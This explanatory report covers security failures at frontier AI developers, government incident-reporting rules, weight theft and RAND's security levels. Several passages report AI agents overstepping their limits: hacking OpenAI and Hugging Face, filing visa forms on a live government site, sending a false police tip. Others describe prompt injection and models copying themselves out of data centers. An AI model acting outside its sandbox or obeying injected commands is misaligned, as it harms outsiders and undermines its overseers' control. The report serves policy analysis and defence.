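# Security Failures at Leading AI Developers and the Government Reporting Requirements That Followed

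## What a security failure at an AI developer is, and what it means to report one

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. These companies hold secrets worth stealing, so they face the same security problems as a bank or a chip maker. Unlike those businesses, they also train AI systems that can get out of the computers used to test them and act on other people's computers. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that by late September 2026 the leading labs' systems had hacked into outside websites and had interacted with US government sites in unexpected ways. Some governments now require developers to report certain such events, and others are considering it. California's legislature passed its reporting law in 2025, before the events of 2026.

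### Weights, agents and test environments

A trained model is stored as a large file of numbers called model weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers, and the developer can't monitor that use or cut off access. A developer can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but it can't do the same to leaked weights.

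An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task by itself, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. Agents can work for long periods without human supervision, as NPR explains in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). To train or evaluate an agent, a developer has to let it try things in a test environment, or sandbox. This is a closed-off set of computers that might contain a mock web shop, a practice copy of a government form or a server for the agent to attack. The sandbox protects outsiders only as long as it is actually closed off.

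People who have never dealt with an AI developer can still have a stake in its security. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin called it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from US companies, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. He was giving an opinion and named no particular theft.

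The evidence on agents is firmer. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, and none of the outsiders he lists was training or testing an agent at the time. (He puts the true number of incidents above 80, but that tally is his own and he works for a security vendor.)

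### Four kinds of failure

The classic security failure is theft by outsiders. An intruder gets an employee's login, finds the servers that store the model's weights and copies the weights out. According to FBI officials cited in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025), Beijing has run an aggressive spying campaign to take trade secrets from US companies. Model weights would be an obvious target for such a campaign.

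An insider can leak material without breaking in, because the company has already given them access. For example, an engineer about to join a competitor might spend their last week copying training code to a private account. An employee who warns a regulator about poor security is doing something different, even if the employer also calls that a leak.

Flaws in the company's own software can cause damage even when no outsider or employee intends harm. Anthropic blamed its incidents mainly on operational failures and on its harness, the software that surrounds a model during a test. According to TechRadar, a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

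The newest kind of failure is an AI agent acting outside its test environment. NPR reported that OpenAI's agents hacked both OpenAI itself and the open-source software platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

Software flaws and straying agents tend to occur in the same incident, because the agent gets out through the flaw. Whether to call the incident a misconfigured test or a rogue agent is partly a choice of emphasis, and a developer has an obvious reason to prefer the first description.

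### When the AI system is the source

US law defined a cybersecurity incident long before these failures and the reporting requirements that followed. The definition covers an event that endangers, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. It also covers violations, or imminent threats of violation, of law, security policies or acceptable-use policies.

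In October 2026 three federal agencies defined a second concept, the control incident. The agencies were NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), the NSA (the National Security Agency) and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test agents. It uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI, because President Trump directed the government to use that term. It defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set, whether those limits define the task or preserve human oversight. The limits may be implicit, and the event does not have to harm an outsider.

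According to the agencies, a cybersecurity incident targets information or a computer system, while a control incident originates with the AI system. A thief who copies weights causes only a cybersecurity incident. An agent that breaks into another company's server on its own initiative causes both, and the attack on Hugging Face fits that description. A control incident can also occur without a cybersecurity incident, and the agencies' examples include agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorization. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) adds the case of the Anthropic model that filed incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after its practice form failed to load. Nobody had hacked the model, and the department reported no compromise of its systems.

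The two categories are not clearly separate. The older definition includes violations of security policies, and a control incident by definition compromises an operator's policies, controls or security measures. A lawyer could therefore classify many control incidents under the older definition too. The agencies acknowledge an overlap, but their example is the straightforward case of an agent compromising someone else's system.

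In a prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in, for example, a web page, and an agent that reads the page obeys them. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed by the attacker rather than "uninstructed", and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. Hoefer defends the exclusion because, although the headlines may look similar, only a prompt injection involves somebody trying to make the system misbehave. A TechRadar article calls the exclusion a blind spot for the organizations affected. Hoefer seems right when the aim is to work out what to repair, since a defence against hostile web pages does little about an agent that misbehaves without an attacker. But the owner of a damaged server gains nothing from the distinction and needs to hear about both kinds of event.

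NIST looks likely to treat cybersecurity incidents that involve AI separately from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering covering security incidents in one part of its revised incident-response guidance and the other problems in a possible second part, because a technically secure system can still do harm.

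### Near misses

NIST, NSA and CISA also define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, if an agent finds a working password for an outside server and a network filter happens to block the connection, that is a near miss because the filter may be off next time.

International aviation rules require investigators to look into near misses under a no-blame principle, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes. The reasoning is that people report their own close calls more readily if the report will not be used to punish them. AI rules differ on whether near misses count as incidents. Most policy definitions, including those of the OECD and the European Union's AI Act, require that harm has occurred, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*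 (2026), while some broader definitions include events that could have caused harm.

One clause of California's law, SB 53, makes unauthorized access to model weights a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under that clause, a developer whose best model was stolen by a foreign intelligence service would not have to report the theft until someone was killed or injured as a result.

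### Negligence and carelessness

Negligence means carelessness in everyday speech, but in law it is a claim with several parts, all of which the person suing normally has to prove. A law page on the UBC Wiki gives the standard list as "duty, breach, cause, and damage", and mentions that some scholars prefer five elements because "cause" covers two separate ideas. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out the American version.

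A negligence claim requires that the defendant owed the injured party a duty of care, as a motorist owes one to pedestrians. A court would have to decide whether a developer owes such a duty to the owner of any website its agent might reach. The defendant must also have breached the duty, for instance by acting carelessly, and the breach must have caused the injury. This means that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them is direct enough, which typically limits liability to injuries the defendant could reasonably anticipate. Finally, the injury must be one the law recognizes. Courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims over purely economic losses, such as lost revenue.

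Carelessness in the everyday sense corresponds only to breach, which is one element of negligence. A developer that leaves a test machine connected to the internet may well have been careless, but if its agent then fills in a form that nobody processes, it is hard to say what the damage was. A company that spends a week cleaning up after an intrusion can quantify its loss, but courts may still be reluctant to award damages for economic loss. Whether a particular developer was negligent depends on the facts of its case.

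The October guidance could affect two of these elements. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the ten practices, though voluntary, are likely to become a benchmark for what counts as reasonable, which would help determine whether a developer committed a breach. The agencies also advise operators to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". That advice would make it harder for a developer to argue that it could not have anticipated an escape through a misconfigured network.

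Under strict liability, unlike negligence, a defendant is liable however careful it was. In a television interview reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the White House's AI task force, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." His remark is closer to strict liability than to negligence, but it is a political position and creates no liability by itself.

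### The clocks of an incident

On July 18, 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, and the police complained of a delay of about two months. Hoefer treats the episode as a case of several overlapping time periods. It helps to distinguish five moments: when the event happens, when the company detects it, when it tells those affected, when it tells the government, and when it tells the public.

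Reports of "delay" often mix up the time a company takes to detect a problem and the time it then takes to report it. TechRadar lists the 72 days the Philadelphia tip went undetected alongside the 84 days between a breach in Australia and OpenAI's notice to the Australian government. The first figure covers only detection, while the second also includes the time OpenAI took to report the breach after learning of it. A company can be good at detection and bad at reporting, or the reverse, and the remedies differ. Slow detection calls for better monitoring, and slow reporting calls for a duty to notify.

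The counts can differ widely. In an invented example, a developer is testing an agent that buys spare parts in a mock web shop.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Days since the incident | Days since detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 24 | A network filter blocks the agent's attempt to reach the open internet. Nobody reads the log. | | |
| March 3 | A software update has switched the filter off. The agent orders parts from a real supplier. | 0 | |
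| May 2 | An engineer finds the order in the logs. | 60 | 0 |
| May 9 | The developer tells the supplier. | 67 | 7 |
| May 16 | The developer tells the government. | 74 | 14 |
| June 1 | The developer publishes an account. | 90 | 30 |

The February event is a near miss, and the March event is a control incident. The developer can truthfully say that it informed the supplier within a week, even though the supplier waited more than two months.

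California's law, as published on Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A mistaken order for spare parts is unlikely to qualify, but if the 15-day rule did apply, the report of May 16 would be a day early. Under a rule of 72 hours from discovery, it would be 11 days late. Neither rule covers the first 60 days, when nobody at the company had looked. A deadline that runs from discovery puts pressure on a company that knows about an incident and stays silent, but it sets no limit on how long a company with poor monitoring can take to discover one. Partly for this reason, *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) recommends that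 every incident report state the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure.

### Commitment, demand and legal duty

NIST's workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) use "incident reporting" only for a formal notification to a designated government body, not for the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. A developer may send such a notification for different reasons, and how much an outsider can rely on receiving one depends on the reason.

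A company may have made a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise that no law requires it to make or keep. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord at the White House that provides for internal evaluations, outside audits and board reviews. Trump called its standards "morally binding", as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. A company that breaks such a promise risks embarrassment and possibly a worse relationship with the government.

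A company may also report an incident because an official told it to. In October Clayton's task force said that AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models without delay and that it would not tolerate late reports. The statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, as UA.News noted in *US requires AI companies to report incidents* and the Polish broadcaster TVN24 noted in *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, both relaying the news site Axios. Such a demand may well work anyway, because a government has plenty of informal leverage over companies that want its contracts and goodwill. But how it is applied is up to whoever holds office, and a company cannot look up exactly what it must report or by when.

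A legal duty settles those points in advance. SB 53 specifies which events a developer must report, to whom and by when, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, as Brookings explains. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, in the AI Safety Newsletter, gives the law's stated purpose as early warning, so that governments can intervene before a theft of weights or a loss of control escalates. The public may still learn nothing, because the bill exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to the text hosted by the law firm Sidley. One argument for this secrecy is that a candid report sets out what failed and what the engineers knew, which, as Hoefer observes, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

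Legal duties of this kind are still uncommon. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) classified 105 records on serious AI incident reporting and found 27 provisions that require or merely recommend a report and 78 confirmed absences. In the United States, federal AI incident reporting was still limited to bills and proposals when Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) published their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on December 1, 2026.

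## Warnings about theft from AI companies since 2023

In 2023 and 2024, outsiders learned about weak security at AI developers mainly from employees and journalists. OpenAI kept one intrusion from the public for more than a year, while its staff argued about whether the company could protect its secrets.

### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The New York Times broke the story in July 2024, relying on two unnamed people, and The Star also ran the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

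OpenAI's executives told staff about the hack at a company meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They thought the hacker was acting privately, without links to any foreign state that they knew of, and so saw no threat to national security.

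That last step is the weakest part of the reasoning, because working out who is behind an intrusion is difficult and the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to check whether this hacker was acting alone. About 15 months passed between the staff meeting and the newspaper story. A similar intrusion might well stay secret today, because the clause on unauthorized access in California's SB 53 covers only model weights.

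Design details can be valuable even without the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who learns one of these techniques gets the benefit without doing the research. The researchers also consider know-how far harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its know-how is spread over code, documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff, which makes an employee forum an obvious place for a thief to look.

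In the week of the Times story, OpenAI also encrypted users' conversations in the Mac version of ChatGPT after an engineer discovered that the app stored them as plain text, according to Fortune (2024).

### Aschenbrenner's memo

After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He later said OpenAI's security could not protect key secrets if foreign actors infiltrated the company.

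OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure. She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

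Most of this reply is about why Aschenbrenner left. It doesn't settle whether OpenAI could have kept out a foreign intelligence service in 2023, which was the subject of the memo. Matt Knight, the company's head of security, told the Times that OpenAI had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. That may be true, but years of investment don't guarantee that a company can keep out a state.

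### What staff told Gladstone AI

Aschenbrenner was one employee in a dispute with his employer, but Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, heard similar complaints at several companies during a study commissioned by the State Department and published in March 2024. According to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, Gladstone spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic.

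Gladstone wrote in its study that many technical staff privately considered security at many of the leading labs "inadequate to resist a sustained IP exfiltration campaign by a sophisticated attacker". (IP exfiltration is the copying of a company's intellectual property out of its systems.) It added that attempts to steal models would probably succeed, "if they have not already", unless the labs received direct help from the US government.

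Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told The Washington Times (2024) that lab employees had taken their laptops to a nearby Starbucks and worked there. His brother Edouard, the chief technology officer, relayed a story to the newspaper about a security official at one lab who was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's own work had appeared. This is poor reasoning, since a spy agency that had stolen a model would have little reason to enter it in a public ranking.

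The study has serious limits as evidence. Gladstone named neither the employees nor their companies, so outsiders cannot check individual complaints and companies cannot respond to them. "Many" staff at "many" labs could mean very different numbers. The sample probably overrepresents worried people, since Jeremie Harris described the project as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers' concerns. Edouard Harris claimed that US technology "is just being stolen on a routine basis", but the article gives no example of a stolen model. The State Department said that the assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views, and Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously.

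Even so, a study with a clearer method gives some support to the complaint that ordinary precautions were missing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. Its list of urgent measures included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, and setting up insider threat programs. Frontier companies had not yet fully adopted these measures, although most were feasible within about a year.

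### The letter of June 2024

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter dated June 4, 2024. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and six of them signed anonymously. The only current employee to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

The letter is about who gets to know about risks at AI companies, including "the adequacy of their protective measures", and does not mention hackers or stolen weights. The signatories argued that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak obligations to share such information with governments, and that not all of them could be relied on to share it voluntarily. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was in force at the time, but Congress had passed no AI law.

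Employees could in principle have filled the gap, but the signatories said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone but their employers. Whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they focus on illegal activity and many AI risks were not yet regulated. An employee who thinks a company's defences are too weak may therefore have no violation to report.

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

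- no agreements that ban criticism over risks, and no retaliation for such criticism through an employee's vested financial benefits;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization;
- a culture of open criticism that still protects trade secrets;
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

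Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* notes that 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul less than two weeks earlier. OpenAI replied to the letter that its staff already had an anonymous hotline, question sessions with the board and a Safety and Security Committee. It also said it had to protect its technology from disclosures that could help malicious actors.

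OpenAI's concern about secrecy is reasonable, since a public description of a security hole can help the next intruder. But the channels it listed were all internal, and the signatories wanted a way to reach regulators and other outsiders. News of the 2023 intrusion, which came out a month later, supports their argument. OpenAI had told its employees about the intrusion but not law enforcement, and the public learned of it only because two people spoke anonymously to a newspaper.

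### RAND's five security levels

Whether security is adequate depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker that a system holding model weights could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, a log of who had access |
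| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through a restrictive interface, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
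| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights outside production use on a fully isolated network, eight independent layers |

SL4 concerns operations that the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 times a year, while SL5 concerns the handful that they treat as priorities. The same intelligence agency could fall under either level, depending on how badly its state wants the weights.

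The hardware limit at SL4 works because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while the text it sends to a user is tiny. If the servers holding a one-terabyte model could send out only one megabit per second, a thief inside the network would need about 93 days to copy the model, which would give the company time to notice. A real service with many users would need a faster connection, so the protection would be weaker. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them very useful and cheap, and others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

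They disagreed even more about the highest security levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

A company also can't reach a security level by being strong in only one area. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. Strong security on the main servers doesn't protect another copy of the weights on a researcher's laptop.

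### Where the companies stand

In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Lisa Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that a few advanced ones might have started on SL4, and that some were much lower. Thiergart, who helps lead a task force that wants to make SL5 possible for US labs, said this was her own estimate, because the companies do not publish their levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3.

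If both estimates are right, the companies improved a little in a year and still cannot be expected to stop a capable state. Neither estimate is an audit, but the essay cites some firmer evidence from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which describes an SL4 measure that lets only approved programs run. The report also describes limits on outgoing data, but Anthropic enforces them in the network, while RAND's SL4 specifies hardware enforcement.

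The better-known public scorecards don't fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, but none of its 37 indicators is devoted to the security of weights. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades twelve companies' written safety frameworks against 65 criteria, but a good framework doesn't guarantee that a company could keep an intruder out.

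*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* defends SL3 as appropriate for the models of its day, because criminals might otherwise steal the weights and spread them widely. It accepts that real assurance would require SL5, but argues that even a safety-minded company shouldn't adopt SL5 alone, partly because it would face pressure from less careful rivals. *Closing the AI Security Gap* instead asks companies to start with the models they use internally, and to guard against leading state groups when one of these poses more risk than their leading public model. This is easier than asking for SL5 for every model, since it means a lower level of security for fewer models.

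In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers AI data centers. Two months later, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still called securing weights against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security.

### Leaks and copying in 2026

Anthropic had three security lapses in two months, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In March 2026, a misconfigured content management system exposed information about Mythos Preview, a then-unannounced model. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, on the day Anthropic began a limited release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach the model.

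The essay describes people gaining access to the model but does not mention anyone copying its weights. The lapses are still hard to reconcile with an estimate of roughly SL3, because RAND lists configuration monitoring and supplier vetting under SL2, the lower level. Anthropic may guard its weights much better than its website or its contractors' accounts, or the SL3 estimate may be too high.

US developers have also accused Chinese competitors of copying their models' capabilities without breaking into their systems, through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reported that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages under 700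 exchanges per account, so per-account limits, one of RAND's SL3 measures, might have done little to stop this.

OpenAI made similar accusations in a letter to a House committee on February 12, 2026. In September, US agencies accused six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from US models on an industrial scale, according to International Business Times UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026).

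Distillation differs from the theft of a file because the copier gets an imitation and the developer can close the accounts. Many AI companies also distill their own models, and Computer Weekly notes that US developers face accusations of training on other people's data without permission. Developers may find it easier to disclose distillation than a break-in, because distillation draws attention more to a foreign rival's conduct than to their own defences. OpenAI's letter to Congress therefore doesn't show that the company would now report an intrusion like the one in 2023.

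The damage a theft could do has grown a great deal since then. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else had it. Two years later, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across almost every major operating system and browser. It could also write working attacks for them without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run.

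RAND's levels describe human attackers, from hobbyists to intelligence agencies. Thiergart argued in 2025 that developers should also treat their own AI models as a new type of insider threat, because a model inside a data center might try to copy itself out or take control of resources.

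## The 2023 voluntary commitments and the first federal reporting requirement

The Biden administration was asking AI companies about their security long before the public learned of the intrusion into OpenAI. In July 2023 it obtained public promises from seven companies, and in October President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the promises remained in place.

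### The promises of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, one of which is about protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The companies promised to treat such weights as core intellectual property, and in particular to:

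- give access to the weights only to people whose job requires it;
- set up a "robust insider threat detection program", in line with the protection of their most valuable trade secrets;
- store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

An insider threat program looks for employees who misuse their access, for example by copying far more files than their work requires.

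"Appropriately secure" doesn't specify which attackers a company must be able to stop, so even a company that could stop only amateurs might claim to have kept the promise. The commitments also applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, they didn't cover the weights of models the companies were already selling. They also didn't cover design details, like those the hacker had taken from OpenAI's employee forum a few months earlier, because the promise was only about weights.

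The companies promised much less about reporting. They agreed to "work toward" sharing information with governments and each other about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to circumvent safeguards, but none promised to report a break-in. OpenAI could therefore sign in July 2023 and still keep an earlier intrusion into its systems secret without clearly violating the commitments.

The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, agreed in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* raised the more specific problem that the companies promised to test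 their models for dangerous behavior but not to base release decisions on the results.

### What the companies could show for their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. They used only evidence the companies themselves had published by December 31, 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

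The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

These comparisons are nearly the same because the Forum's six members are the first seven signatories minus Inflection. Inflection signed early but scored only 36.7%, so signing early doesn't seem to be what matters, although one company is weak evidence. The Forum's members also got some points for belonging, since the researchers accepted membership as evidence of information sharing. That affects at most two of the 30 indicators, or about 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups.

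Weight security had the lowest score of the eight commitments. Five frontier developers and cloud companies earned points for it:

| Company | Secure environment for weights | Insider threat program | Access limited to relevant staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |

The paper gives two different averages for this commitment. The abstract gives 17% and counts Palantir, a data analysis company, among 11 companies that scored zero. The results section gives 22.9%, and the detailed tables show Palantir with full marks. Palantir's score explains the whole difference. Without its three points, the overall average would fall only from 53.3% to 52.7%.

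A "No" in the table means that Wang and colleagues did not find sufficient public evidence of a safeguard, though the company may still have had it. Companies had promised to report publicly on what their models could do, but not on how they protected the weights, and a detailed description of those protections could help someone steal the weights. Still, a company reveals very little by saying that it has an insider threat program, and Anthropic had said that it had one.

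At least some companies were probably behind on the work they had promised, rather than doing it without disclosing it. RAND's 2024 list of urgent measures that frontier companies had not fully adopted included insider threat programs and tighter limits on access to model weights.

The companies also scored poorly on sharing information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, for agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's AI testing body, examine their models. Such access helps the government assess a model's risks, but it does not replace notification of a security breach.

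The study can't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did, because it has no scores from before July 2023. The researchers recommend that companies making such commitments publish a report six months later on what they did about each one.

### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023, President Biden issued *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers.

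Congress had passed no law imposing such a duty on AI developers, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act gives the president powers to ensure that US industry can supply the national defense, including the power to demand information from companies, for example to study what an industry can produce. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security already used this power to survey industries that matter to the military. The Mercatus Center notes that the scope of the president's authority under the act depends on the definition of "national defense". The statutory definition covers homeland security as well as military and energy production.

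The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception. Because this definition is hard to apply to a model before it is trained, the order required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one addition or multiplication) until the Secretary set other technical conditions. The threshold was lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

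Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster of exactly that size would take 1,000,000 seconds (10^26 ÷ 10^20), or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for models. In practice it would take longer, because clusters don't run at their theoretical maximum.

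A developer above the threshold had to give the government, on an ongoing basis, information about:

- its current and planned training, including the physical and cybersecurity protections for the training process;
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous.

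Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, the third item had to include any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events through its tools, or copy itself.

Much of the reporting requirement overlaps with the promises of July 2023, but a company now had to tell the government how it protected its weights, whereas before it could just claim that it did. Companies had to describe their safeguards, not report incidents. A company whose model was stolen would arguably have had to disclose the theft, because someone else then possessed the weights. An intrusion like the one at OpenAI, in which the hacker did not reach any weights, would not clearly have fit any item on the list of required disclosures.

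### The survey and the proposed rule

The Bureau sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2024), the Bureau surveyed companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. The Defense Production Act generally prohibits the government from publishing the answers, so outsiders cannot check what the companies said about their security.

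In September 2024 the Bureau proposed a rule that would turn this one-off survey into a regular duty. The process would have worked as follows:

| What the company has to do | When |
|---|---|
| Notify the Bureau of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months | Every quarter, on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15 |
| Answer the Bureau's questions | Within 30 days |
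| Complete an incomplete notification or answer | Within 14 days |
| Answer follow-up questions | Within 7 days |
| Confirm that it has nothing to report, once it no longer has such activities | Every quarter, for seven quarters |

A company planning to start a large training run in August would have had to notify the Bureau by April 15. If the Bureau sent its questions on May 1, the company would have had to answer by May 31, about two months before the training began. The government would have learned early which models were coming and how their developers meant to protect them.

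The rule would have been much less useful after a break-in. If an intruder had copied the company's weights on June 10, no deadline would have started, and the company could have said nothing until the government's next round of questions. The Bureau could have asked about past intrusions then, because it had added a fourth topic for "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". Its notice attributes this topic to Biden's order, but the order lists only the other three.

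Few companies would have had to report. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that complying with the rule would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, a small burden for a business that can afford a training run above the threshold.

The Bureau asked for comments on how often companies should report, how it should store the answers, and which thresholds it should use. Omaar (2024) criticized the use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, a submission from the think tank Center for Data Innovation. One weakness of these thresholds is that better algorithms let a company train an equally capable model with less computing power. RAND reported that the computing power needed halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a model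 that needed 10^26 operations in 2024 would need only about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, and its developer would not have to report it.

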